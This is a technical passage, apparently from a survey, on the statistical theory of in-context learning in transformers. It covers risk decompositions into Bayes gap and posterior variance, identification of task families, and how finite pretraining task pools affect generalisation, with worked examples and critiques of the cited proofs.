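Another reply concerns how much pretraining is needed. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) studies Hölder functions, which correspond to p = ∞. Its transformer approximates a local polynomial estimator instead of storing a basis for the whole input space. The estimator fits a polynomial to the examples near the query and gives closer examples more weight. The first layers compute each example's distance from the query, its weight, and the powers needed for the polynomial. The later layers fit the polynomial by gradient descent in a number of steps proportional to log n.

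Since the same procedure works everywhere in the input space, the number of parameters grows only as log n. The model reaches the minimax rate with about n^(2s/(2s+d)) log³n pretraining prompts. Ching and colleagues compare this with n^((2s+2d)/(2s+d)) log n for Kim and colleagues' model. With d = 2, s = 2 and n = 1,000, the powers of n are 100 and 10,000. The logarithms narrow the gap to about 33,000 versus 69,000, before unknown constants, so the saving becomes clear only for longer prompts.

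In simulations with three input dimensions and prompts of 15 to 35 examples, their transformer had lower error than a tuned local cubic fit. The transformer had trained on two million functions from the same distribution as the test functions, which the local fit could not use. Like Kim and colleagues, they do not prove that gradient training reaches the required solution, although the theorem holds for any solution whose training loss is close enough to the minimum.

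Their result doesn't close the gap between the two rates when the shared basis is rougher, because a local polynomial fit relies on the function being smooth near the query. If the basis functions have only smoothness s₀, the fit has the slower rate for s₀, however quickly the coefficients shrink. Reaching the faster rate still requires learning the basis from other tasks.

Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, extend the local approach to inputs that lie on several curved surfaces with different dimensions and smoothness levels. If a fraction πₖ of the inputs lies on surface k, that surface gets about nπₖ examples, and the minimax rate is the sum of

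πₖ(nπₖ)^(−2sₖ/(2sₖ+dₖ))

over all surfaces. A rare surface is harder to learn but also appears less often among the queries. With enough pretraining and good optimisation, their transformer reaches this rate.

Seo and Kim also prove a matching lower bound that holds for any number of pretraining tasks. The bound applies to the worst-case task distribution, which offers nothing to learn in pretraining that would improve the rate. Tasks that share a rough basis are a more favourable case, because the model can use what it learned about that basis from earlier tasks on each new prompt.

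## Irreducible error as posterior variance

Kim and colleagues bound the error of one type of transformer on tasks that share a single basis. Wakayama and Suzuki start from an identity that holds for any model and let the pretraining distribution mix several kinds of task. In their theory, the irreducible error is the posterior variance.

To generate a prompt, they choose one of J task families, each with a fixed probability, and draw a function from that family's prior. One family might contain linear functions, and another might contain combinations of Hermite polynomials. The inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, the outputs are noisy, and every function's values lie between −B and B. Each pretraining prompt has L examples, and the risk is the average squared error of the predictions made after 1, 2, …, L examples.

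### Splitting the risk

Let M\*(P) be the Bayes predictor's output for the prompt P. The error of any other model M splits into

f(x) − M(P) = [f(x) − M\*(P)] + [M\*(P) − M(P)].

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term. For a given prompt, M\*(P) − M(P) is a fixed number, while f(x) − M\*(P) averages to zero because M\*(P) is the posterior mean of f(x). The cross term therefore vanishes on average, which leaves

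E(f(x) − M(P))² = E(M\*(P) − M(P))² + E[Var(f(x) | P)],

or risk = Bayes gap + posterior variance. The model M appears only in the Bayes gap. Once the tasks, inputs and noise have fixed distributions, the posterior variance depends on nothing but the number of examples in the prompt.

By the law of total variance, the posterior variance before an example equals the expected posterior variance after it plus the variance of the shift that the example causes in the posterior mean. The variance of the shift cannot be negative, so another example lowers the posterior variance on average or leaves it unchanged. In the earlier case of a constant observed with noise, the tenth observation lowers the posterior variance from 0.1 to 0.0909, and the variance of the shift is the difference, 0.0091. A particular example can still raise the posterior variance, for instance by contradicting the family that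 had looked most likely.

The posterior variance averaged over prompt lengths can be much larger than its value after the last observation. For the same constant with L = 9, the average over the nine lengths is 0.214, more than twice the value after nine observations.

### How close a trained model gets to the Bayes predictor

Theorem 3.2 bounds the Bayes gap for a simplified transformer with uniform attention, which weights all examples equally instead of computing a weight for each, as ordinary attention does. An encoder network turns each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) into m non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The model averages each of these numbers over the examples, and a decoder network uses the averages and the query to make a prediction.

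Equal weights suit this setting because the examples are drawn independently once the task is fixed, so their order carries no information. Wakayama and Suzuki show that averaging a model's predictions over every possible order never increases its risk. If the user chose each example in response to earlier ones, or if the data distribution changed within a prompt, the order could matter and the argument would fail.

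The m numbers can act as a histogram. If the space of pairs is divided into m cells and the encoder indicates which cell each pair falls in, the average gives the share of examples in each cell. The decoder must then compute the posterior mean from these shares. This loses the exact position of each pair within its cell, so the theorem needs a Bayes predictor that is not too sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

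The Hölder condition makes this precise. If the i-th pair and the query together move by a distance δᵢ, the Bayes prediction may change by at most a constant times

(1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ^α, with 0 < α ≤ 1.

With α = 1, moving one of n examples by δ can change the prediction by at most about δ/n. The constant observed with noise satisfies this bound, since its posterior mean moves by δ/(n+1).

Uncertainty between two very different tasks can violate the condition. Suppose w is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each observation is w plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The posterior mean is then tanh(S), where S is the sum of the observations. When S is near zero, moving one observation by δ moves the prediction by about δ, however long the prompt is. Such prompts are very rare when the prompt length n is large. At n = 100, for example, S has mean 100 or −100, depending on w, and standard deviation 10.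 Wakayama and Suzuki therefore require the condition only on a set of prompts with high probability, and they argue that common mixtures, such as linear and finite-series regression, satisfy it on such a set.

Up to constants and logarithms, the bound on the Bayes gap is

m^(−2α/(d+1)) + m/(LT) + 1/T.

The term that is a power of m is the approximation error. Pairs have d + 1 dimensions, so each of the m cells is about m^(−1/(d+1)) wide. The other terms come from finite pretraining. In the proof, the models have a complexity of about m + L, with m for the encoder and L for the decoder's outputs at the L positions of a prompt. Dividing this by the LT predictions made in pretraining gives m/(LT) + 1/T.

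For example, let d = 2, α = 1, L = 10 and T = 10,000. The best m is about (LT)^(3/5), or 1,000, which makes the approximation error and m/(LT) both 0.01, while 1/T is only 0.0001. Making the prompts ten times longer, or using ten times as many, reduces both 0.01 terms to 0.004. Kim and colleagues' bound does not include this benefit of longer pretraining prompts, because it counts each prompt as one data point. Longer prompts cannot entirely replace new tasks, since the 1/T term remains however long the prompts are, and T counts only prompts with independently drawn tasks.

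The theorem applies to the model with the lowest training loss, whether or not gradient training finds it. It does not cover softmax attention, where the attention weights depend on the whole prompt.

Parts of the proof do not seem to fully support the theorem. The bound does not include the decoder's size, and the proof accounts for the decoder only through its L outputs on a prompt. A bound for a network that can fit many different functions would normally include a term that grows with the network's complexity. The averaged features also omit the number of examples averaged. For the noisy constant, the prediction should be 0.3 after one observation of 0.6 and 0.54 after nine, but if the nine pairs are identical, the decoder receives the same average in both cases. The proof also constructs a separate decoder for each prompt length, while the trained model has a single decoder for all lengths.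 It is safer to treat the dependence on LT as a plausible scaling law than as a settled guarantee.

### Different prompt lengths and inputs at inference

Because Theorem 3.2 averages over lengths, it doesn't guarantee much at any one of them. An average gap of 0.01 over ten lengths could mean a gap of 0.1 at one length and none at the others. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, treat the number of examples at inference separately. With T tasks, L pretraining examples per task and n examples at inference, their bound on the excess risk is of order

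T^(−1/s) + L^(−1/(d+1)) + n^(−1/(d+1)) + 1/L,

where s measures the effective dimension of the distribution over tasks. The bound also suggests how to divide a fixed budget. With s = 3, d = 2 and a million examples, the best split is about 1,000 tasks with 1,000 examples each, which makes the first two terms 0.1 each.

Liu and colleagues describe the term in n as an inference-time error that a larger pretraining budget cannot reduce. They measure it as the excess over the best predictor in their class for n examples, so it is not the posterior variance. Such an excess can arise when prompts at inference differ in length from those in pretraining. Suppose a model is trained to predict constants from noisy observations, with 99 examples in every prompt, and learns to multiply their average by 0.99. Given one observation, it should multiply by 0.5 instead, and its Bayes gap is 0.48, almost as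 large as the posterior variance of 0.5. With nine observations, the gap is only 0.009. Pretraining on more 99-example prompts would not reduce these gaps, but including short prompts could.

Wakayama and Suzuki show in Theorem 3.4 that if the inputs change but the tasks and noise stay the same, the Bayes gap changes by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new prompt distributions. This distance is the smallest average amount that prompts must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant grows with the sensitivity of both the model and the Bayes predictor to small changes, so limiting the model's sensitivity may make it more robust.

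Such a shift can also change the posterior variance, which depends on where the inputs lie, although Wakayama and Suzuki write that it affects only the Bayes gap. Take f(x) = wx, with w drawn from N(0,1) and noise of variance 1. One example at x = 1 leaves a posterior variance of 0.5 for a query at x = 1. If the example and the query are both at x = 2, the posterior variance is 0.8. This increase comes from the new inputs, so pretraining on them would not remove it.

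### The cost of not knowing the family

When pretraining mixes several families, a prompt has to reveal the family as well as the function. Theorem 3.3 bounds the cost of this. Let F be the true family and π its probability in the mixture. For prompts from F, the average posterior variance is at most

minimax risk of F + 5B² [ ((1−π)/π) e^(−Dn/2) + (J−1) e^(−Cn) ].

If the predictor knew the family, the minimax risk alone would bound its error, since a Bayes predictor's average error cannot exceed the minimax risk. The rest of the bound is the identification error. To derive it, let ω be the total posterior probability of the wrong families. The posterior variance under the mixture is the average of the variances within the families plus the variance between the families' mean predictions. No variance within a family exceeds B², so giving weight ω to wrong families changes the average by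 at most B²ω. The mean predictions differ by at most 2B, so the variance between them adds at most 4B²ω. The two contributions total at most 5B²ω.

The remaining step is to show that ω shrinks quickly. Each new example multiplies the odds of a wrong family against the true one by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the new output under the wrong family divided by its density under the true family. Under the theorem's assumptions, the logarithm of this ratio averages −D or less at every step, whatever the earlier examples were. After n examples, the log-odds have therefore fallen by at least Dn on average.

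The proof uses only half of that fall, which reduces the prior odds (1−π)/π to ((1−π)/π)e^(−Dn/2). Misleading examples may make the fall smaller than this, but for each of the J − 1 wrong families this happens with probability at most e^(−Cn). The constant C is larger when D is large and the log ratio fluctuates little.

For two equally likely families of functions bounded by 1, with D = 0.5 and C = 0.1, the identification error is at most 5(e^(−n/4) + e^(−n/10)). At n = 10 this bound is 2.25, which is uninformative because the posterior variance of a function between −1 and 1 is never above 1. The bound drops below 1 at n = 17 and reaches 0.034 at n = 50. This is still larger than 1/n = 0.02, the usual order of the error in estimating a single parameter.

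A value of 0.1 for C is also generous. Suppose each family predicts a normal distribution with the same variance, and the two means are always the same distance apart. The log ratio then has variance 2D, and C is D/16, or 0.031. The bound is then 1.05 at n = 50 and 0.034 at n = 160. Most of the looseness comes from the proof. If S is the log-odds of the wrong family, then ω is at most ½e^(S/2), and averaging this over the normal distribution of S bounds the identification error by 2.5e^(−Dn/4), which is 0.0048 at n = 50.

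The number of families, J, matters much less. The required prompt length grows with the logarithm of J, so with D fixed and C held at 0.1, going from two to 1,000 equally likely families takes about 69 more examples. For infinitely many families, the bound is useless, and Wakayama and Suzuki suggest replacing J with some measure of the complexity of the task space.

When linear functions are compared with series that have no constant or linear terms, D is proportional to Δ²/(σ² + V), where Δ² is the mean square of the true function and V bounds the prior uncertainty about a function's value. Halving the size of the function therefore quadruples the number of examples needed to identify its family. The zero function belongs to both families, so its source can't be identified from any prompt. Choosing the wrong family for a very small function adds little prediction error, since the predictions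 under both families are soon near zero, but the theorem does not account for this.

In this example, Wakayama and Suzuki establish the steady fall in log-odds only after an initial number of examples, while the theorem assumes it from the start. If one family contains another, there may be no positive D.

In their abstract, Wakayama and Suzuki present as their key finding that the posterior variance is "determined solely by the difficulty of the true underlying task". The theorem supports a weaker claim, because it gives only an upper bound and the posterior variance also depends on the prior within the family. For example, if the noisy constant has a prior variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the posterior variance after nine observations is 1/109, or about 0.009, while the minimax risk over all real constants is still 0.111.

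### Experiments with mixed families

Wakayama and Suzuki tested the theory on an equal mixture of two function families, for which they could calculate the Bayes predictor exactly. The families are linear functions w·x and functions w·tanh(x), with tanh applied to each coordinate. The inputs have five dimensions, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The model is a 12-layer GPT-2 transformer without positional embeddings, which is closer to the transformers used in practice than the theorem's uniform-attention model.

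To study the Bayes gap, they varied T from 128 to 8,192 and L from 1 to 15. Every run had 10,000 steps of 64 prompts, so with T = 128 the model trained on each prompt about 5,000 times. The gap generally fell as either T or L increased. They then pooled the results, fitted three curves, and used R² to measure the share of the variation each curve explains.

| Fitted curve | R² |
|---|---|
| a + b(LT)^(−β) + c/T | 0.912 |
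| a + bT^(−β) | 0.030 |
| a + cL^(−γ) | 0.016 |

This shows that both quantities matter, but it is weak evidence for the product LT. The pooled data vary in both T and L, so a curve that ignores one of them is unlikely to fit well, and the joint curve has an extra parameter. A stricter test would compare the joint curve with one that has separate powers of T and L. Wakayama and Suzuki claim support only for the general trend, not for the exponents.

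To study the error at inference, they trained on 12.8 million prompts with 15 examples each, which brought the Bayes gap below 0.01. The transformer's error closely followed that of the Bayes predictor. After three or four examples, it nearly matched the error of an oracle, a Bayes predictor that knows the true family. This took far fewer examples than the worked bound would suggest, partly because the families are easy to tell apart. The weights centre on 3 in the linear family and on −3 in the tanh family. At an input of five ones, linear functions give about 15 and tanh functions about −11.

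A harder experiment had more noise and a third family, in which each coordinate x was replaced by x|x|. The table gives the average posterior probability of the wrong families and the squared prediction errors.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Wrong families, n = 3 | Wrong families, n = 5 | Transformer's error, n = 5 | Bayes predictor's error, n = 5 | Oracle's error, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
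| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.0010 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
| 0.3 | 0.080 | 0.0025 | 0.282 | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 0.093 | 0.0054 | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 |

More noise slows the identification of the family, as the theory predicts. The errors are far lower than after one example, when the Bayes predictor's error was between 18 and 23 and the oracle's was between 4 and 6. But the extra error from not knowing the family does not increase with the probability of the wrong families. At n = 5, the Bayes predictor's error exceeds the oracle's by 0.096 at the lowest noise level and by only 0.003 at the highest, where the wrong families are five times as probable. A few prompts with large mistakes may dominate these averages.

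### Two meanings of "irreducible"

Wakayama and Suzuki present their result as an addition to the work of Jeon and colleagues, and write that the irreducible error in that work "manifests as Posterior Variance". The two quantities are different. Jeon and colleagues' irreducible error is the noise, which remains even when the predictor knows the task, while the posterior variance is then zero. Wakayama and Suzuki's risk excludes the noise.

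The posterior variance v corresponds instead to Jeon and colleagues' in-context term, and the noisy constant shows the exact relation. The Bayes predictor gives the next output a normal distribution with variance v + σ², while a predictor that knows the constant uses variance σ². The average log loss of a normal distribution is ½ ln(2πe × variance), so not knowing the task costs

½ ln(1 + v/σ²)

nats at this step. With v = 0.1 and σ² = 1, this is the 0.048 nats found earlier for the tenth observation. Over the first n observations the costs add up to ½ ln(n+1), which is exactly the information that the prompt carries about the constant. For ten observations, the total is 1.2 nats.

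If the noise is normal but the posterior is not, the formula gives an upper bound, because a normal distribution has the largest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. The added loss in nats also depends on the noise. With noise of variance 0.01, the same posterior variance of 0.1 would add 1.2 nats. The table compares the parts of the error for the tenth observation of the constant, with σ² = 1.

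| Source of error | Wakayama and Suzuki | Jeon and colleagues | Squared error | Log loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the output | left out | "irreducible" | 1 | 1.419 |
| Uncertainty about the task after the prompt | posterior variance, "irreducible" | in-context term | 0.1 | 0.048 |
| Imperfect pretraining (here, a model that uses the plain average) | Bayes gap | error in learning ψ, plus any departure from Bayesian prediction | 0.011 | 0.005 |

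The match in the last row is looser. Jeon and colleagues' predictor handles probabilities perfectly but has to learn the shared parameters ψ from a finite corpus. The Bayes predictor in Wakayama and Suzuki's theory already has the correct prior, and the Bayes gap covers every difference between a trained network and that predictor, including those caused by the limits of the architecture.

How noise counts toward the error also depends on what the model has to produce. *Diffusion Transformers Are Provably Optimal In-Context Generators* (Fu, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) studies models that generate samples instead of predicting a single number. If the examples fit both a task where a robot passes an obstacle on the left and a task where it passes on the right, the average action could steer the robot into the obstacle. The natural target is therefore the posterior predictive distribution,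 which averages the tasks' output distributions, weighted by each task's posterior probability given the prompt.

Fu and colleagues measure error as the total variation distance between the generated distribution and the true task's output distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any event. Random variation in the outputs is part of the target, so it adds no error. The total error is at most the error in learning and sampling the posterior predictive distribution plus that distribution's own error from the finite prompt. This is only an upper bound, unlike the identity for squared error. For a class of smooth output distributions, they prove that the error from the finite prompt falls at a rate of √(log n/n) and that no method has a faster worst-case rate.

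## The error left by a fixed pool of tasks

The posterior variance is the Bayes predictor's average error when test tasks come from the pretraining distribution. If every pretraining prompt uses a task from a fixed pool of K tasks, that distribution contains only those K tasks, and a new task lies outside it. The posterior variance can then be close to zero even when the prediction is wrong.

### A pool of two constants

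Suppose the pool contains only the constants −1 and +1, observed with noise of variance 1. As before, the Bayes predictor outputs tanh(S), where S is the sum of the observations. The output is close to −1 or +1 unless S is near zero.

Now let the test task be 0.5. The log-odds of +1 against −1 are 2S, and each observation raises them by 1 on average, because 0.5 is closer to +1 than to −1. As the number of examples grows, the prediction therefore converges to +1, and its squared error converges to (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 rather than 0. The table compares this predictor with the one for constants drawn from N(0,1).

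| Examples n | Squared error at 0.5, pool of −1 and +1 | Squared error at 0.5, N(0,1) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.093 |
| 99 | 0.25 | 0.010 |

With no examples, both predictors output 0. The pool's predictor is no more accurate with 99 examples than with none. Its posterior variance, 1 − tanh²(S), is practically zero by then, so the variance does not reflect the error. More pretraining prompts from the same pool would not reduce this error, since the predictor already has the lowest possible pretraining error.

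The size of the error depends on the test task. For a test task of 0.9, the error tends to 0.01. For a test task of 0, the log-odds have no drift, but their typical distance from zero keeps growing, so the prediction is usually close to −1 or +1 and the error tends to 1. For test tasks drawn from N(0,1), the error tends to the average squared distance from the task to the nearer of −1 and +1, which is 0.404.

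In Wakayama and Suzuki's identity, the error equals the Bayes gap plus the posterior variance because the cross term vanishes. That term vanishes only if the test tasks follow the prior, so the identity does not apply to these new tasks from outside the pool.

### Why theorems about fresh tasks do not apply

Kim and colleagues assume that test tasks come from the pretraining distribution. Ma and colleagues allow a different test distribution, so their theorem is the natural one to try. Let π be the pretraining distribution, μ the test distribution, M\* the Bayes predictor for π, and G the trained model's Bayes gap under π. For functions bounded by R, their Proposition 2.1 gives

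excess risk ≤ 4R √[(χ²(μ,π) + 1) G] + 2 E(M\*(P) − f(x))²,

where the last average is over test tasks from μ.

The chi-squared divergence χ²(μ,π) measures how much more often μ produces some tasks than π does. For a finite set of tasks, it is the sum of μ(w)²/π(w) over all tasks w, minus 1. If the pool contains −1 and +1 with equal probability and every test prompt uses +1, the divergence is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. If the pool has K equally likely tasks and every test prompt uses the same one, the divergence is K − 1, which is finite but can be large.

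The denominator is zero at 0.5. Ma and colleagues define the divergence as infinite in such cases, so the bound is useless. The bound is also useless for any finite pool when test tasks come from a normal distribution, because almost every such task lies outside the pool. Their proof estimates the model's errors on test tasks by reweighting its errors on pretraining tasks, which cannot account for tasks that never occur in pretraining.

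A sharper proof would not help, because the last term alone tends to 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 in the two-constant example. Ma and colleagues show that this term shrinks only for tasks in the support of the prior, which for a finite pool means the pool's own tasks. They list a change of support among the cases where fine-tuning may still help. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) similarly requires the prior to give the true task positive probability in its theorem on how quickly the posterior concentrates on that task. A pool of K tasks gives each one probability 1/K, which leaves probability 0 for a new task, so the theorem does not cover new tasks.

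### Bayes predictors for the pool and for all tasks

For linear regression, both Bayes predictors have exact formulas. Let the tasks be weight vectors w₁, …, w_K, drawn once from N(0, I), the normal distribution with independent coordinates of variance 1. The dMMSE estimator (short for discrete minimum mean squared error) predicts with the weighted average

ŵ = Σₖ pₖ wₖ, where pₖ is proportional to exp[ −Σᵢ (yᵢ − wₖ·xᵢ)² / (2σ²) ].

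A task whose predictions fit the prompt well gets a large weight. When the input is always x = 1, the pool contains only the tasks −1 and +1, and σ² = 1, this formula reduces to tanh(S).

If tasks instead come from the full normal distribution, the Bayes predictor is ridge regression,

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs in the prompt and y holds their outputs. This is the w that minimises the squared misses on the examples plus σ² times its own squared length. For the constant it gives S/(n+1), the Bayes prediction from the first worked example.

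dMMSE has the lowest possible average error on the pool's tasks, and ridge regression has the lowest on new tasks from the normal distribution. Ridge regression does not use the pool, so its expected error is the same on a randomly drawn pool as on new tasks. A model that fully minimised its pretraining loss would make the same predictions as dMMSE, and so have the same errors on new tasks.

### Transformers that depart from their pool

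Raventós and colleagues tested whether transformers do this by pretraining them on pools of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) tasks and comparing the trained models with both formulas. Their main experiments used the eight-layer transformer and the eight-dimensional tasks described earlier.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's error closely matched that of dMMSE, the Bayes predictor for the pool. It was near the optimum on pool tasks and did badly on new ones. With larger pools, the transformer had a higher error than dMMSE on pool tasks, and so a larger Bayes gap, but a much lower error on new tasks. Departing from dMMSE allowed it to solve these new tasks. With the largest pools, it nearly matched ridge regression on both pool tasks and new ones.

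To test whether the models had seen too few prompts per task to learn the pool, Raventós and colleagues raised the number of prompts per step from 256 to 512 and then 1,024, with the pools unchanged. The extra prompts moved the predictions away from ridge regression just below the threshold, which lies between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same threshold.

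The effect of more data changes at the threshold, but error fell gradually as the pools grew. Raventós and colleagues infer that the change would become a sharp transition with unlimited prompts per task, but finite experiments cannot rule out memorisation after even longer training.

They also considered whether the transformer was using a blurred version of the pool. They replaced each pool task with a narrow normal distribution centered on it and chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. The resulting Bayes predictor did better than dMMSE, but the transformer did better than both.

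In another test, which resembled the two-constant example, Raventós and colleagues took pairs of tasks from the pool and tested the models on tasks between them, rescaled to a similar length. At the midpoint, a model trained on 32 tasks did as badly as dMMSE. A model trained on 1,024 tasks did better than dMMSE but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

The threshold depends on the model. A four-layer transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and training it on eight times as many prompts did not change this. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse overall. Raventós and colleagues also varied the input dimension d, using a larger model and longer prompts for higher dimensions. The thresholds were about 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for d = 8, 16 and 32, or about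 2,048 tasks per dimension.

### Why dMMSE needs an exponentially large pool

This linear growth is far slower than dMMSE would need. With a long prompt, dMMSE puts nearly all its weight on the pool task closest to the true one, so it does well only if every possible task has a close neighbour in the pool. Task vectors of equal length lie on a sphere with d − 1 dimensions. Covering it with patches of radius r takes on the order of r^(−(d−1)) tasks, so the squared distance to the nearest task shrinks only as K^(−2/(d−1)). *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rate for dMMSE's error on new tasks when prompts are very long.

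Once the pool is large enough for this rate to apply, halving the error takes 2^((d−1)/2) times as many tasks. This factor is about 11 for d = 8, 46,000 for d = 32 and 8 × 10¹⁴ for d = 100.

With a smaller pool, dMMSE can do worse than always predicting zero. With d = 100 and 2²⁰ tasks of equal length, the nearest pool task is typically so far from a new one that dMMSE's squared error with a very long prompt is about 1.07 times the variance of the true outputs. Always predicting zero would give an error equal to that variance.

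### An exact theory for linear attention

Lu and colleagues calculate how a simple trained model behaves between these extremes. Inputs have variance 1/d in each coordinate, so w·x has variance 1 for a typical task, and the label noise has variance ρ. They measure error against the noisy labels, which makes ρ the lowest possible value. The model is one layer of linear attention, and its prediction is essentially

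M(P) = xᵀ Γ [ (d/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ ].

The bracket is a noisy estimate of w, and Γ is a d × d matrix learned in pretraining. In the full model, Γ has one more column, for the average squared output in the prompt, but this column does not appear in the limiting formulas.

Because the prediction is linear in Γ, pretraining is an ordinary regression problem with about d² unknown numbers and T data points, one for each prompt. Lu and colleagues add a penalty on the size of Γ and give formulas for any penalty, but their main results let it shrink to zero. (The penalty applies to the model's weights in pretraining, whereas ridge regression within a prompt penalises the task's weights.)

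The theory describes large d with n/d, κ = K/d and t = T/d² held fixed. A prompt needs on the order of d examples to determine d weights. The pool needs on the order of d tasks to show how task vectors vary in every direction, and pretraining needs on the order of d² prompts to determine Γ. For d = 100, these are hundreds of examples and tasks, and tens of thousands of prompts.

#### More prompts can increase the error

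With unlimited tasks and very long prompts, the error is

1 − t + ρ/(1 − t) for t < 1, and ρt/(t − 1) for t > 1.

For ρ = 0.01 this gives:

| Prompts, t = T/d² | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on new tasks | 0.52 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The error falls, rises without limit as t approaches 1, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. At t = 1 the model has just enough parameters to fit every pretraining label exactly, including the noise, which requires very large entries in Γ. With more prompts, the noise averages out. A penalty on Γ lowers the peak, so the divergence comes from training without regularisation. Lu and colleagues expect no such peak in large language models, which mostly train on new text at each step instead of fitting a fixed dataset.

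#### The transition at K = d

When prompts for pretraining are plentiful, the matrix that linear attention learns is close to

Γ = R(R + qI)⁻¹, with q = (1 + ρ)d/n,

where R is the average of wₖwₖᵀ over the pool. Along a direction in which the pool's tasks have mean square v, the model multiplies its estimate of w by v/(v + q). Longer prompts make q smaller and bring this factor closer to 1, unless v is zero.

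A pool of K < d tasks leaves at least d − K directions with v = 0. Pretraining does not reward the model for using these directions, so the model treats any information about them in the prompt as noise. On average, a fraction 1 − κ of a new task's squared length lies in these directions.

Lu and colleagues measure the result as the error on new tasks minus the error on the pool's tasks. As n/d and T/d² grow in a fixed proportion, this gap tends to

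(1 − κ) × [1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)] for κ < 1, and 0 for κ > 1,

where c = nd/T. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, but its general formula implies the version here.) For example, let κ = 0.5, ρ = 0.01 and c = 0.2. The gap is then 0.5 × 1.002 = 0.501, about half the variance of the true outputs. With d = 100, these values could mean a pool of 50 tasks, 1,000 examples per prompt and 500,000 pretraining prompts.

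Generating more prompts from the same 50 tasks would reduce c, but the gap could not fall below 0.5. In this model, that part of the error is irreducible unless the pool changes. With 200 tasks, the gap would tend to zero.

#### The cost of a pool slightly larger than d

The transition describes what happens with unlimited prompts. If t is finite and greater than 1, a pool with κ > 1 still has a cost. For very long prompts, the error on new tasks is

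ρ + ρκ / [(κ − 1)(t − 1)].

At t = 2 and ρ = 0.01, this gives 0.03 for κ = 2, compared with 0.02 for unlimited diversity:

| Pool size, κ = K/d | 1.1 | 2 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on new tasks | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.021 | 0.02 |

The factor κ/(κ − 1) is the average of 1/v over all directions. A pool only slightly larger than d covers some directions very thinly, so pretraining estimates the corresponding parts of Γ poorly. More prompts from the same pool can correct this. With κ = 2, raising t from 2 to 11 lowers the error from 0.03 to 0.012. Without label noise, the formula gives zero error.

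So a finite pool does not always leave a permanent error. For linear attention, once the pool has more than d tasks, the error disappears with enough examples and prompts. If prompts are limited in length, a gap between new and pool tasks remains. For large pools, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/κ, so doubling the pool roughly halves it. By contrast, halving dMMSE's error at d = 100 requires a pool 8 × 10¹⁴ times as large.

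#### Which divergences come from removing the penalty

For κ < 1 and a fixed t > 1, the formula without a penalty also gives the strange result that the error on new tasks grows without limit as prompts get longer. In directions that the pool does not span, the prompt's estimate of w contains only sampling noise, which shrinks as n grows. A fit with no penalty can still use this noise to match the label noise in pretraining, but only with very large coefficients. A new task has a real component in those directions, which the model multiplies by the same coefficients.

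The order of the two limits therefore matters. If prompts become infinitely long before the penalty goes to zero, the error stays finite at

1 − κ + ρ + ρκ² / [(t − κ)(1 − κ)],

which is 0.513 for κ = 0.5, t = 2 and ρ = 0.01. Simulations with a very small penalty and long prompts followed the diverging curve. Lu and colleagues suggest that making the penalty depend on n/d could remove the divergence, but they leave open whether there is a good reason to choose it that way. The missing half of the signal is still there in the finite version, so regularisation cannot remove the term 1 − κ.

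Some steps in the derivation are heuristic arguments from random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of large random matrices. Lu and colleagues therefore call their formulas "results" instead of theorems. Simulations, mostly at d = 100, agree closely with the predictions. This supports the formulas for the simplified model, but larger transformers need separate tests.

### Tests on full transformers

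Lu and colleagues trained four models with more complex architectures, from linear attention with all its usual weight matrices to three blocks of softmax attention with small neural networks. All showed double descent. If the peak depends on T/d², the number of prompts at which it occurs should grow as d². The fitted exponents were 1.87 for full linear attention, 1.66 for softmax attention alone, and 2.13 and 2.08 for the two- and three-block models. These are roughly in line with the predicted exponent of 2, though the softmax-only exponent is noticeably lower.

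Lu and colleagues also varied the pool size for the two-block transformer, with n = d and T = 10d². The gap between new and pool tasks fell towards zero at a value of κ somewhat below 1, and the curves for d = 20, 40 and 80 were similar. They suggest that a more powerful architecture may need fewer tasks than linear attention.

A small gap does not by itself show that a model has learned to solve new tasks. A model that always predicts zero has almost no gap, because it does about equally badly on both kinds of task. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* gives a milder example with nonlinear tasks in 24 dimensions. Increasing the pool from 24 to 192 tasks narrowed the gap for both learners. For the learner with fixed features, the gap narrowed partly because its error on the pool's tasks rose, while the other learner mainly improved on new tasks.

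In the model from *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), tasks with more dimensions also require a larger pool to reach a comparable error on new tasks.

Lu and colleagues present their transition as an explanation of the one that Raventós and colleagues observed. Both occur at a pool size proportional to d, but the constant is about 1 task per dimension for linear attention and about 2,048 for the transformers. At d = 8, the transition for linear attention would come at about 8 tasks, where the transformers still behaved like dMMSE.

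The two transitions probably have different causes. Linear attention learns only how task vectors vary in each direction and, as Turnbull and Simon point out, cannot express the dMMSE solution. It fails on new tasks when the pool leaves some directions out. The eight-layer transformers could also learn the individual tasks, and with a few dozen tasks they did so even though the pool covered every direction. A theory of linear attention therefore cannot predict how large a pool must be before such a transformer stops memorising it.

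## Does a wider pretraining class leave only the test class's difficulty?

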